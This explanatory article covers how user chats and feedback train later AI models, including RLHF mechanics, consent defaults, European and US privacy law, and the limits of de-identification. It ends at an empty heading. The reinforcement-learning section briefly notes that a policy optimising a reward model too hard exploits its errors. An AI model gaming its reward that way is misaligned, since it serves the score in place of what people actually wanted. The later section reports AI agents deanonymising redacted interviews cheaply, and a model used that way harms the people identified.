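# Training deployed AI models on user interactions and feedback, and whether it reduces the need for paid human input

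## How a model in use can learn from the people who use it

Training on user interactions means using what people say and do with an AI product to train later versions of the model behind it. A chatbot or coding assistant in daily use produces a long record of questions, complaints, ratings and edits, and parts of that record show whether a response was any good. Companies usually get such evidence by paying annotators, also called labellers or raters, to write, rate, compare or correct model outputs. Users provide similar evidence for free, so one might expect a company with many users to need fewer annotators. Whether that is right affects how models come to behave and whether annotation survives as paid work.

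The leading companies use both user interactions and paid human input. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, if their settings allow it. It also has vendors and experienced professionals create data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar arrangement, covering the chats and coding sessions of users who press a feedback button or otherwise allow their data to be used. Anthropic still pays crowd workers to choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

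### From a prompt to a changed model

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal but is nearly useless as an assistant. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and user data competes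 with annotators' work mainly at this stage.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a message telling a landlord that the boiler has stopped working. The chatbot writes a formal letter. The user replies that it should be a short text message, so the chatbot writes two sentences, and the user taps the thumbs-up. The company's log now contains a prompt, two responses, a correction and a rating. The correction and the rating are both user signals. A user signal is anything a user does that the company records and treats as evidence about a response.

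The simplest way for an engineer to turn this log into training material is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the next-token prediction of pretraining on a smaller set of prompts with good responses. The engineer would add the landlord prompt and the two-sentence text to that set, and training would make the text more probable after the prompt. As Lambert explains, this method trains the model token by token towards one specific response. It gives the model no example of what to avoid.

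The log can also provide a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with a record of which one somebody judged better. Here the text message counts as better than the letter. This is an approximation, because the user never saw the two side by side and the model wrote the text message with the help of a correction it didn't have when it wrote the letter. A tenant who wanted a document for their records would have preferred the letter.

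Preference pairs can train a reward model, a model that predicts how people would judge a response. Developers usually make one out of a language model by fitting it with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then

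P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

If the reward model scores the text message 2.0 and the letter 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%, chance that a judge prefers the text message. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores would not change the 82%.

Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded choice, so the penalty is larger when that probability is lower. For the tenant who preferred the text, the penalty is −log(0.82), about 0.20. If the tenant had preferred the letter, it would have been −log(0.18), about 1.70, and the weights would have moved much further. Probabilities suit the problem better than a fixed ranking because judges disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*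 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that annotators who had passed a screening test agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The formula has no term for who judged a pair, so it treats a pair from a paid annotator and one from a tenant with a cold flat the same way. This makes user feedback seem like an easy substitute for paid annotation in theory. Whether it works depends on whether the users' judgements were sound and whether the users who left one resemble those who did not.

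In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model under training is known as the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing responses. The policy writes several responses to the landlord prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the policy in effect maximised

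*r* − β log(π / π₀)

where *r* is the reward model's score for a response, π is the probability that the policy gives to that response, π₀ is the probability that the model gave to it before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely as it used to be costs 2.3β points. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a policy that pursues the estimate hard enough will find the places where it is wrong.

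If the training works, the next person who asks for a message to a landlord gets two sentences at the first attempt. One preference pair would not be enough to achieve this. The InstructGPT reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Some developers use other methods. Lambert describes direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned score with a check of the answer. Such a check works for a sum or a program that must pass its tests, but it is less useful for a message to a landlord.

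On-policy data are produced by the same version of the model that is now in training, but logs almost always come from an older version. The tenant was correcting an earlier version of the chatbot, and the new one may no longer tend to write letters. A new model also has no outside users to learn from until people outside the company can use it. OpenAI says that interactions with its other products helped to train GPT-6 Astra, but interactions with Astra itself did not.

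### Adaptation without training

The tenant got a shorter message within seconds, without any training, because the correction was part of the text the model read before it wrote again. This is called in-context adaptation, and it can noticeably improve a model's answers. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built from, 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues put well-chosen examples in front of GPT-3's instructions, the figure fell to 71%, so a prompt alone closed part of the gap. But the effect lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt.

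Memory features make such adaptation last longer. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example in a public chatbot from Meta. After a user's turn, the system could store a one-line summary, such as "I have a black cat". When the summary seemed relevant to a later turn, the system added it to the text the model used to write its reply. The model's weights did not change, so a stored note that this tenant likes short messages would help only this tenant, and the next customer would still get the letter.

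Only training on logs can spread what a model learns from one user to all users, and it is slow. BlenderBot's designers used the phrase "continual learning", but they explained in a footnote that training would run in successive large batches and that the model would not update while in use. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has described a recommendation system that does update continuously, training on users' actions as they arrive. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* contrasts this with the batch training that most services use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of data collection and 3 September as the release date, so its newest data, whether or not it came from users, was four weeks old at release.

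### What users' actions can tell

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives, while implicit feedback has to be inferred from the user's behaviour. That behaviour can almost always be interpreted in more than one way.

| User signal | Kind | Likely reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or emoji reaction | Explicit | The response was good or bad | The user liked or disliked the tone |
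| Choice between two responses | Explicit | The chosen response was better | The user skimmed one of them |
| Praise or complaint in words | Explicit | The response was good or bad | The user was joking or testing the system |
| Correction or added detail | Implicit | The response missed something | The user has thought of something new |
| Same request repeated | Implicit | The response failed | The user wants several versions |
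| Suggested edit accepted | Implicit | The edit was right | Nobody has checked it yet |
| Leaving the chat | Implicit | The task is finished | The user gave up |

Users correct a model far more often than they praise it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 26.5% tried again with some feedback, 4.8% tried again without any, and 1.25% expressed satisfaction. Nearly a third of all messages therefore followed a response that had apparently fallen short, and most of those gave some hint of what was wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't do unless the user adds a reason.

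Interconnects offers a rule of thumb for the whole field that direct feedback from paid people is the scarcest and highest in quality, while signals from ordinary use are plentiful but worse. The rule isn't based on measurement, and "quality" here can mean either an annotator's concentration and adherence to instructions or a user's knowledge of what the request was for. The early systems differed considerably in how much they relied on each.

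### Early systems

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot" that made small talk. At each turn, a classifier estimated from the other person's words whether they were satisfied. If so, their reply became a new example for the bot to imitate. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the bot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" The answer also became a training example. The researchers periodically retrained the bot on everything it had gathered.

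The researchers scored the bot on how often it picked the right reply out of twenty candidates. After training on 20,000 examples from conversations between two people, it scored 30.3%. Adding 60,000 imitated replies and 60,000 answers to the bot's question raised this to 39.7%. Training on 60,000 human-to-human examples alone gave 39.1%, so on this measure the 120,000 added examples helped about as much as 40,000 more human-to-human ones. When the bot was already trained on all 131,000 human-to-human examples, the gain shrank to 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%. Each answer to the bot's question helped about three times as much as each imitated reply, and the answers helped slightly more when the researchers retrained the bot halfway through collecting them. Adding the bot's own utterances as examples lowered the score from 30.3% to 22.7%, even after the researchers filtered for satisfied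 partners.

This is a real case of substitution, but the "users" were crowdworkers on a paid task. The experiment shows what such data can do once somebody supplies them, and little about what unpaid users would supply. Small talk also suits this method because both parties do the same thing, so a person's reply is a fair model for the bot's. An assistant has a different role from its users and shouldn't learn to write as they do.

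InstructGPT, by contrast, took its prompts mostly from customers and its judgements from paid contractors. The customers were trying earlier versions on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models, where a recurring notice told them that the company might train on their data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues assembled about 13,000 prompts with example responses written by contractors, 33,000 with contractors' rankings of several responses, and 31,000 with no human label. The unlabelled prompts came only from customers and were used for reinforcement learning. Contractors had to write the first prompts because customers sent few instructions to a model that could not yet follow them.

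Annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was trained using customers' questions, but nobody asked the customers whether they liked its answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that an annotator who reads only the prompt may mistake what the person who wrote it wanted. A second group of annotators, who had produced no training data, agreed with the first, but this did not show that either group had understood what the customers wanted.

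Shuster and colleagues at Meta argued that paid data collection does not scale and may miss what ordinary users care about, so they put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States and asked users for feedback. The companion paper, *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), had already tested learning from feedback with crowdworkers acting as users. In that study, retraining on successive rounds of feedback brought further improvement. Feedback on a model with 3 billion weights also helped one with 175 billion, so old logs can still be useful for training a much larger successor.

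In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported that the public had 353,000 conversations with the bot and gave more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. In the portion they analysed, 31% of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once, but only about 2% of bot messages received a thumbs-up and about 2% a thumbs-down. A classifier labelled about 30% of participants as hostile or trying to provoke the bot.

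The researchers went back to crowdworkers to check how reliable the feedback was. The crowdworkers rated 90% of the liked messages as good, against 82.5% of messages without feedback, so a thumbs-up added only a little information. A thumbs-down added more but was far from reliable, since crowdworkers rated 46% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate as good. Three workers checked each of about 23,000 messages, making about 69,000 paid judgements in total.

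Xu and colleagues then built a reward model from both the crowdworkers' ratings and the users' feedback. They used it to train BlenderBot 3x, which gave good responses 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. This large improvement can't be credited to the users alone, and their free feedback had created new work for the crowdworkers.

### Four meanings of demand for human input

Whether user data reduce the need for paid human input depends on how that need is measured. One measure is the number of paid labels a company needs to bring a single model to a given standard. The self-feeding chatbot bears on this number, which can matter a great deal to a small developer. Lambert puts the data budgets that open research groups could not afford in the early days of this kind of training at $100,000 to $1 million. Another measure is the total hours of paid work across all models and companies, which matters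 to people looking for annotation work. One can also ask what skills the paid work requires. None of these measures includes the unpaid input of users, which is also human input.

Paid labels per model can fall while total paid hours rise. In an invented example, a company buys 100,000 comparisons a year for its one model, at two minutes each, for a total of 3,333 hours. Its users then contribute more unpaid ratings, which replace 60,000 of the comparisons, so paid labels per model fall by 60%. But the company has also begun to release four models a year, so it buys 160,000 comparisons, and its paid hours rise to 5,333. If the comparisons it still buys are ones users cannot judge, such as whether a contract clause would stand up in court, and each takes a lawyer ten minutes, the total rises to 26,667 hours, and most of the people who did the old work are not qualified to do the new work.

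The evidence from real cases is also mixed. InstructGPT combined unpaid prompts with paid judgements, and each made the other more useful. With BlenderBot 3x, free ratings created paid checking work. OpenAI's disclosure mentions experienced professionals, which suggests a change in the skills needed. But neither that document nor Anthropic's equivalent gives the number of labels or hours, so they show only that both paid and unpaid input are used.

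Even a clear fall in paid labels could have causes other than training on user interactions. Companies also use AI feedback, in which a model judges responses in place of a person, and automatic checks like those used for verifiable rewards. Either can reduce the need for annotators, even at a company that never trains on its users' logs.

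## Obtaining users' consent: settings, defaults and law

The company needs permission to train a model on the tenant's correction and thumbs-up. The tenant has probably given it without noticing, because most chatbots for the general public have training switched on by default. This is an opt-out arrangement, in which the company uses conversations until the user objects, whereas an opt-in arrangement would require the user's agreement first.

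### What the companies do by default

OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user turns this off, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), training on chats with the Gemini assistant depends on a setting called Keep Activity. In an earlier version of the notice (Google, 2025), the setting was on by default for adults and off for users under 18.

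GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, moved its coding assistant Copilot to an opt-out arrangement on 24 April 2026, after giving a month's notice in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). At Meta, only users in Brazil and Europe could keep their data out of training, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). BGR reported that when Meta began training on EU users' chats with its assistant in 2025, it sent them notifications linking to an objection form. Proton, which sells privacy software, also says the right to object to Meta's training depends on where the user lives.

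| Service | Default for consumers | Where to change it | How long the company keeps chats | Business customers | What opting out reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Training on | Settings, Data Controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | No training unless they opt in | New conversations only |
| Claude (Anthropic) | User must choose; the switch was preset to "on" in 2025 | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve Claude" | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | No training unless they agree or send feedback | New chats, and stored chats in later training runs |
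| Gemini (Google) | Training on for adults | Gemini Apps Activity, "Keep Activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it; three years if a person has reviewed them; 72 hours with the setting off | The organisation's administrator controls the settings | Future chats |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ (GitHub) | Training on | Settings, Privacy | No period in the announcement | Excluded from training | No promise about data already used |
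| Meta AI (Axios) | Training on | Objection form in the EU; no opt-out in most countries in 2024 | Users can delete chats | Consumer service | Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training |

In 2025, Microsoft's general chatbot, also called Copilot, and xAI's Grok likewise had training turned on by default for most consumers, who could turn it off in the settings. Microsoft promised on its help page that opting out would keep both past and new conversations out of later training. None of these companies offers to remove what a finished model has already learned.

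Users who opt out of training lose more features with some services than with others. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* gives instructions for turning off training while keeping old chats. With Gemini, one setting controls both training and chat history. A user who turns off Keep Activity loses the record of new chats, and Google warns that some connected apps also stop working. Anyone who wants to keep a record of their chats therefore has a reason to leave training on, whatever they think of it.

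Leaving the setting on may also mean that people read the chats. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes an in-app notice in which Google tells users not to enter anything they would not want a person to review. Google's reviewers assess whether responses were poor or harmful and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve later responses. This is annotation work, so here the default setting supplies paid annotators with material instead of replacing them. OpenAI says its authorised staff may also read chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out.

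Almost all providers give business customers better terms. According to heise's *Only with opt-out* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub exclude business customers' conversations from training by default, and GitHub also exempts students and teachers with free Copilot Pro accounts. This affects what models can learn. Lawyers at large firms, for example, are likely to use business accounts, so consumer logs will contain fewer examples of lawyers correcting contracts than the product's total use would suggest. An AI company that wants such corrections may still have to pay for them.

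A company may still keep data that is exempt from training. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for organisations with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives safety as the purpose. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November enterprise customers could keep these records on their own servers.

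Under its terms, GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, which are folders of code that is not public. But its Copilot assistant has to read some of that code while the owner is working, and GitHub may train on what Copilot processes. This can include code around the cursor, file names, the structure of the repository, and suggestions the programmer accepted or changed. A programmer who read only the sentence about stored repositories would be misled about what stays private.

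### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Unlike its competitors, Anthropic long trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly enabled this. It ended that policy in late August 2025, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the coding tool Claude Code when used through those plans.

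Anthropic put the question to existing users in a pop-up window and to new users at sign-up. It first gave existing users until 28 September to decide, then extended the deadline to 8 October, according to its log of policy changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The company's announcement, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), described this as giving users a choice.

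The window's design favoured consent to training. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now", and a small switch for training that was already on. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Users who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch accepted the new terms and also allowed training. Anthropic did ask everyone, which is more than a company does when it only edits a policy, but users who paid no attention still allowed training by default, as they would under a plain opt-out.

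Anthropic's new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed, although the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) describes Claude as now using "previously private conversations". Anthropic's training data can include an entire related conversation, so a user who reopened a chat from 2024 to add one question could make everything they had already written there subject to the new terms.

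Users who allowed training also agreed to let Anthropic keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. According to heise's *Opt-out required* (2025), the company's reason was that models take 18 to 24 months to develop and that consistent data over long periods makes their behaviour more stable. This explains why Anthropic would want more than 30 days, but not why it chose five years, which covers two and a half development cycles even if each takes 24 months.

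A user can change the setting at any time, but the change doesn't affect training runs that have already started. Suppose someone allows training in November, and Anthropic starts a training run in February that includes their chats. If they switch the setting off in March, the February run still includes their data, and any model it produces will have been trained on that data. A run that starts in April should exclude both their new and stored chats, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. Deleting a chat also keeps it out of future training. In its summary of the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic still told users that they could control whether their conversations improve its models.

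### What a click on thumbs-up sends

Conversations can also enter the training data through feedback. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under one of Claude's answers, Anthropic stores the entire conversation, not just the rated answer, for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler began the chat by pasting in a doctor's letter about asthma, to ask whether damp could make it worse. An hour later they get the short message to the landlord and tap the thumbs-up, which sends the letter along with the rating. Engineers have good reason to want the context, since they can't judge a two-sentence message without seeing the request. They have much less use for the doctor's letter, but the user can't leave it out when tapping the button.

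Anthropic sets some limits on its use of feedback. It removes the link between the feedback and the user's identity before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. It also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless somebody copied that content into the chat. However, a name in the doctor's letter would remain even after an email address was removed from the record.

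Sending feedback can also override a user's decision to opt out. Wheeler notes that Anthropic may process what users report through feedback even if they have opted out of training. Anthropic applies the same five-year rule to feedback from commercial customers, so an employee can send a conversation that the employer's contract would otherwise keep out of training. Similarly, if a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps. Trained staff review this material, and Google can keep it for three years.

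Safety checks are a further exception. Anthropic may train its misuse-detection models on conversations that its systems flag, whatever the user's setting. Google also uses chats to protect its services when Keep Activity is off. A user who switches off training has therefore refused only one use of their chats, and the company may still read or learn from them.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal ground for processing information about an identifiable person. For training on chats, companies usually choose between consent and legitimate interests, and each leads to a different design for the settings page.

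Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a clear action. They can withdraw it at any time, but this does not make earlier processing unlawful. In *Planet49* (2019), a case about cookies, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a pre-ticked box is not consent. An opt-out default would fail this test because the user takes no action to agree.

A company that relies on legitimate interests can process data without asking first. In Europe, Google relies on legitimate interests to train on typed chats, but on consent to use audio and Gemini Live recordings to improve its services. Accordingly, Google uses typed chats unless the user turns Keep Activity off, and uses recordings only if the user allows it.

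A company that relies on legitimate interests has to pass a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the national regulators, applied the test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. For the tenant's chat, it would run roughly as follows:

1. **The interest.** It must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Making a chatbot better at writing messages would probably qualify, whereas "future innovation" might be too vague.
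2. **Necessity.** The company must have no less intrusive way of reaching the same goal. It can probably justify using the request and the correction, but it would struggle to explain why it needs the landlord's name or the doctor's letter. If chats from volunteers would do as well, it may not need the tenant's chat at all.
3. **Balance.** The company's interest must not be outweighed by the rights and interests of the people in the data. What they could reasonably expect counts here, so it matters whether the company told the tenant about training in plain words or left it in a long policy.

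Safeguards can tip the balance in the company's favour. The Board's examples include masking personal details, leaving time between collecting data and using them so that people can act, and letting people opt out from the start without giving a reason. The opt-out switch is therefore part of the legal argument for training without consent, and that argument is weaker if few users can find the switch.

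The GDPR also gives people a right to object to processing under legitimate interests. They must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. An opt-out switch that users can use without giving a reason offers more than this minimum. People who appear in other users' chats may only be able to make the formal objection, because they have no account in which to opt out.

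The three steps are not enough to justify processing the tenant's mention of asthma, because data about health, religion, sexuality and similar matters fall under a stricter rule that requires more than a legitimate interest. People often tell chatbots about such matters. The Board left these special categories out of its analysis, which makes them one of the weaker points in the legal position of any company that trains on chats by default.

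The Decoder argues that Anthropic's preset switch was unlawful because pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. That argument holds only if Anthropic relied on consent. According to Wheeler, the revised policy cited a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI benefits society, and a preset switch does not by itself invalidate that legal ground. The design could still breach the GDPR's separate requirement that processing be fair and transparent. It would also be awkward for a company to tell a regulator that it never needed users' agreement after presenting the window to them as a choice.

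The first major test came in Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because OpenAI had shown no legal ground for training on personal data. The following month OpenAI added a way to turn off chat history and training, and the service returned. Users might otherwise have waited longer for that setting. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data before identifying a proper legal ground. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

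Meta fared better in court from the start. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adults in the EU, accepting that the company had a legitimate interest in doing so. Training on private chats is harder to justify than training on public posts, because people writing private chats expect a much smaller audience.

The European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would settle the main question by amending the GDPR to state expressly that companies may develop AI systems on the ground of legitimate interests. Companies would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, and people would gain an unconditional right to object. The draft would also allow some sensitive data to remain if a company had tried to avoid and remove it. These changes would make the opt-out model legally safer for companies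 in Europe, but would also require them to let people opt out without giving a reason, which is currently a helpful safeguard rather than a duty.

### American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. California gives consumers rights to notice and deletion, and lets them stop companies from selling their data, but a company that trains its own model on its users' chats is not selling that data. The main federal rule is a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces.

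Under this rule, a company gets into trouble mainly by breaking its promises. FTC staff warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it loosens its data practices, for instance to start training AI, and tells people only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. In 2004 the FTC brought a case on similar grounds against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, because it had promised not to rent out customers' details, then rewrote its policy and rented out details it already held.

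Anthropic and GitHub seem to have designed their changes with this danger in mind. Both announced them openly and gave users time to respond. Anthropic excluded dormant chats, and GitHub preserved the choice of anyone who had already refused to let it collect data for product improvement. Resumed chats fit this approach least well, since they may contain text that a user wrote under an earlier promise. Otherwise, American law mostly requires a company to be honest about its default, whichever one it chooses.

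### What users understand

Opt-outs protect people only if they know the option exists. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford study by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats. Even after reading the policies closely, the researchers could not always establish what a company did, and an ordinary user is unlikely to do better in the minute before starting a chat.

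The Stanford team studied documents rather than users' beliefs. For *It's a Fair Game, or Is It?*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 chatbot users. They found mistaken ideas about how the systems handle data, and interfaces that made the risks harder to understand. The sample is too small to show how common these mistaken ideas are, but it does show that people can use chatbots regularly and still hold them.

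Research on other kinds of consent has found larger effects. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to take part, and about 96% when they had to tick one to stay out. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues found that moving the refusal button from the first page of a cookie banner to the second raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Chatbot users might take more care, because sharing a conversation about one's health is more personal than signing up for surveys or dismissing a cookie banner. But Anthropic's pop-up had much in common with those banners, and Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub do not report in their announcements what share of users refuse.

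### Whether training should be on by default

Companies favour opt-out defaults because they yield more data. GitHub reports that training on interactions from Microsoft employees led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages, and it expects data from a wider range of users to improve Copilot on a wider range of tasks. It gives no figures, and a higher acceptance rate does not prove that the code is better. Its expectation is still plausible, because Microsoft's programmers are not typical of everyone who writes software.

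The need for a large volume of data is a weaker argument for opt-out defaults at the largest companies than at small ones. If a chatbot has 100 million users and only 2% opt in, the company still has two million contributors, many more than it would need to supply the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. At the same rate, a small developer with 50,000 users would have 1,000 contributors, which could be too few for rare languages or unusual tasks.

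The better argument for opt-out is that it can produce a more representative sample of users. Suppose 10% of a service's users are programmers. Under opt-in, if 20% of programmers and 2% of everyone else agree to training, programmers make up 53% of contributors, and the next model may learn to answer a question about a boiler as if a programmer had asked it. Under opt-out, if 80% of programmers and 95% of everyone else leave training on, programmers make up about 9% of contributors, close to their share of users.

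Engineers can partly correct such a skew by giving more weight to groups they know are underrepresented, but they cannot adjust for differences that nobody recorded. An opt-out system also produces an unrepresentative sample of all use, because it leaves out business customers and the people who care most about privacy.

The same numbers can be used to argue against an opt-out. It gives a fuller sample largely because many people never make a decision, which also makes it doubtful that they agreed. A company could avoid this problem by asking every user a plain question with two equally prominent buttons and no preset answer. It would lose some data but learn how many people really agree. It could also pay people to take part, which would recover some of the data but might attract a different unrepresentative group.

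Asking users for consent, however clearly, leaves out the other people mentioned in their conversations, such as a landlord. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that Facebook's revised policy covers what other people tell Meta's assistant about a user, including messages that the user had shared with them. Someone who pastes in a friend's private message to ask for advice therefore decides for both of them. Opt-in would make such cases less common, but the person who wrote the message would still have no say.

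Children can click a consent button without being able to judge the consequences. Google's 2025 terms left the training setting off for under-18s, and Meta said it would leave minors' data out of its training in the EU. Both rules depend on knowing a user's age, and a 13-year-old who claims to be 18 gets the adult default. The only protection left for that child is whatever the company removes from the conversation after collecting it.

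## Protecting, storing and deleting users' conversations

Companies usually remove some of the personal details from a conversation before training on it, a step called de-identification. According to OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, the aim is to take personal identifiers out of training sets "wherever possible". OpenAI removes account details, then runs a program called Privacy Filter, which strips out names, contact details and account numbers. Google disconnects Gemini chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them.

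### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler had written the following message, and a filter had replaced the names with labels in capitals:

> I rent the flat above BUSINESS in PLACE. The boiler has been off since the ferry strike started, and the damp is making my asthma worse. I'm the cathedral organist, so nobody can come round on Sunday mornings. Please write to NAME, who owns the building.

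Few places have both a cathedral and a ferry service that has recently been on strike, so a news search would probably turn up the town, and the cathedral's website may well name its organist. Anyone who looked up both would learn that a particular person has asthma and a problem with their landlord. Each detail is harmless alone, and a filter that looks for names would leave it in. A stricter filter could delete the strike, the cathedral and the Sundays, but that would also remove the reason a good message should suggest a weekday.

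Re-identifying people in anonymized data used to take time and skill, but AI agents have made it quick and cheap. In 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews with people about their use of AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a published work and used language models with web search to trace six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

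Li could check only the matches that the models found. To measure how many they missed, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose names they knew. They then masked the named entities in a sample of transcripts whose subjects models had already identified, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. The people the interviews were based on had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own web pages, so they were easier to find than most chatbot users would be.

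An AI company wouldn't need the web to identify who wrote an anonymous prompt, because it holds older chats under its users' account names. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested how well real anonymous prompts could be matched to such a history. They turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and looked for the closest conversation from a known user. This linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50–75% of the users of coding agents, and for up to about 10% of users in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. With the same settings, the method also wrongly matched up to 10% of the people who had no history in the data. The coding figure comes from only about 30 users, but programmers tend to return to the same project, which makes them easier to recognise.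 Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made almost no difference.

De-identified logs can also reveal users' personal traits or lead to false inferences about them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then used a model to infer each person's country, gender and age from the rest. The model inferred country well and gender fairly well overall, but it misidentified half of the women as men, largely because it associated technical topics with men.

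Filters are still useful because they make it less likely that a reviewer will recognise a neighbour or that a model will learn somebody's phone number. But reviewers see whatever the filters miss. Four contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider that they had seen users' real names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Meta replied that it limits what contractors see but lets them use some personal information on personalisation projects.

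De-identification can also take away users' control over their chats. Once Google has separated a reviewed chat from the user's account, the user can no longer delete it. The Keep Activity setting also doesn't stop Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

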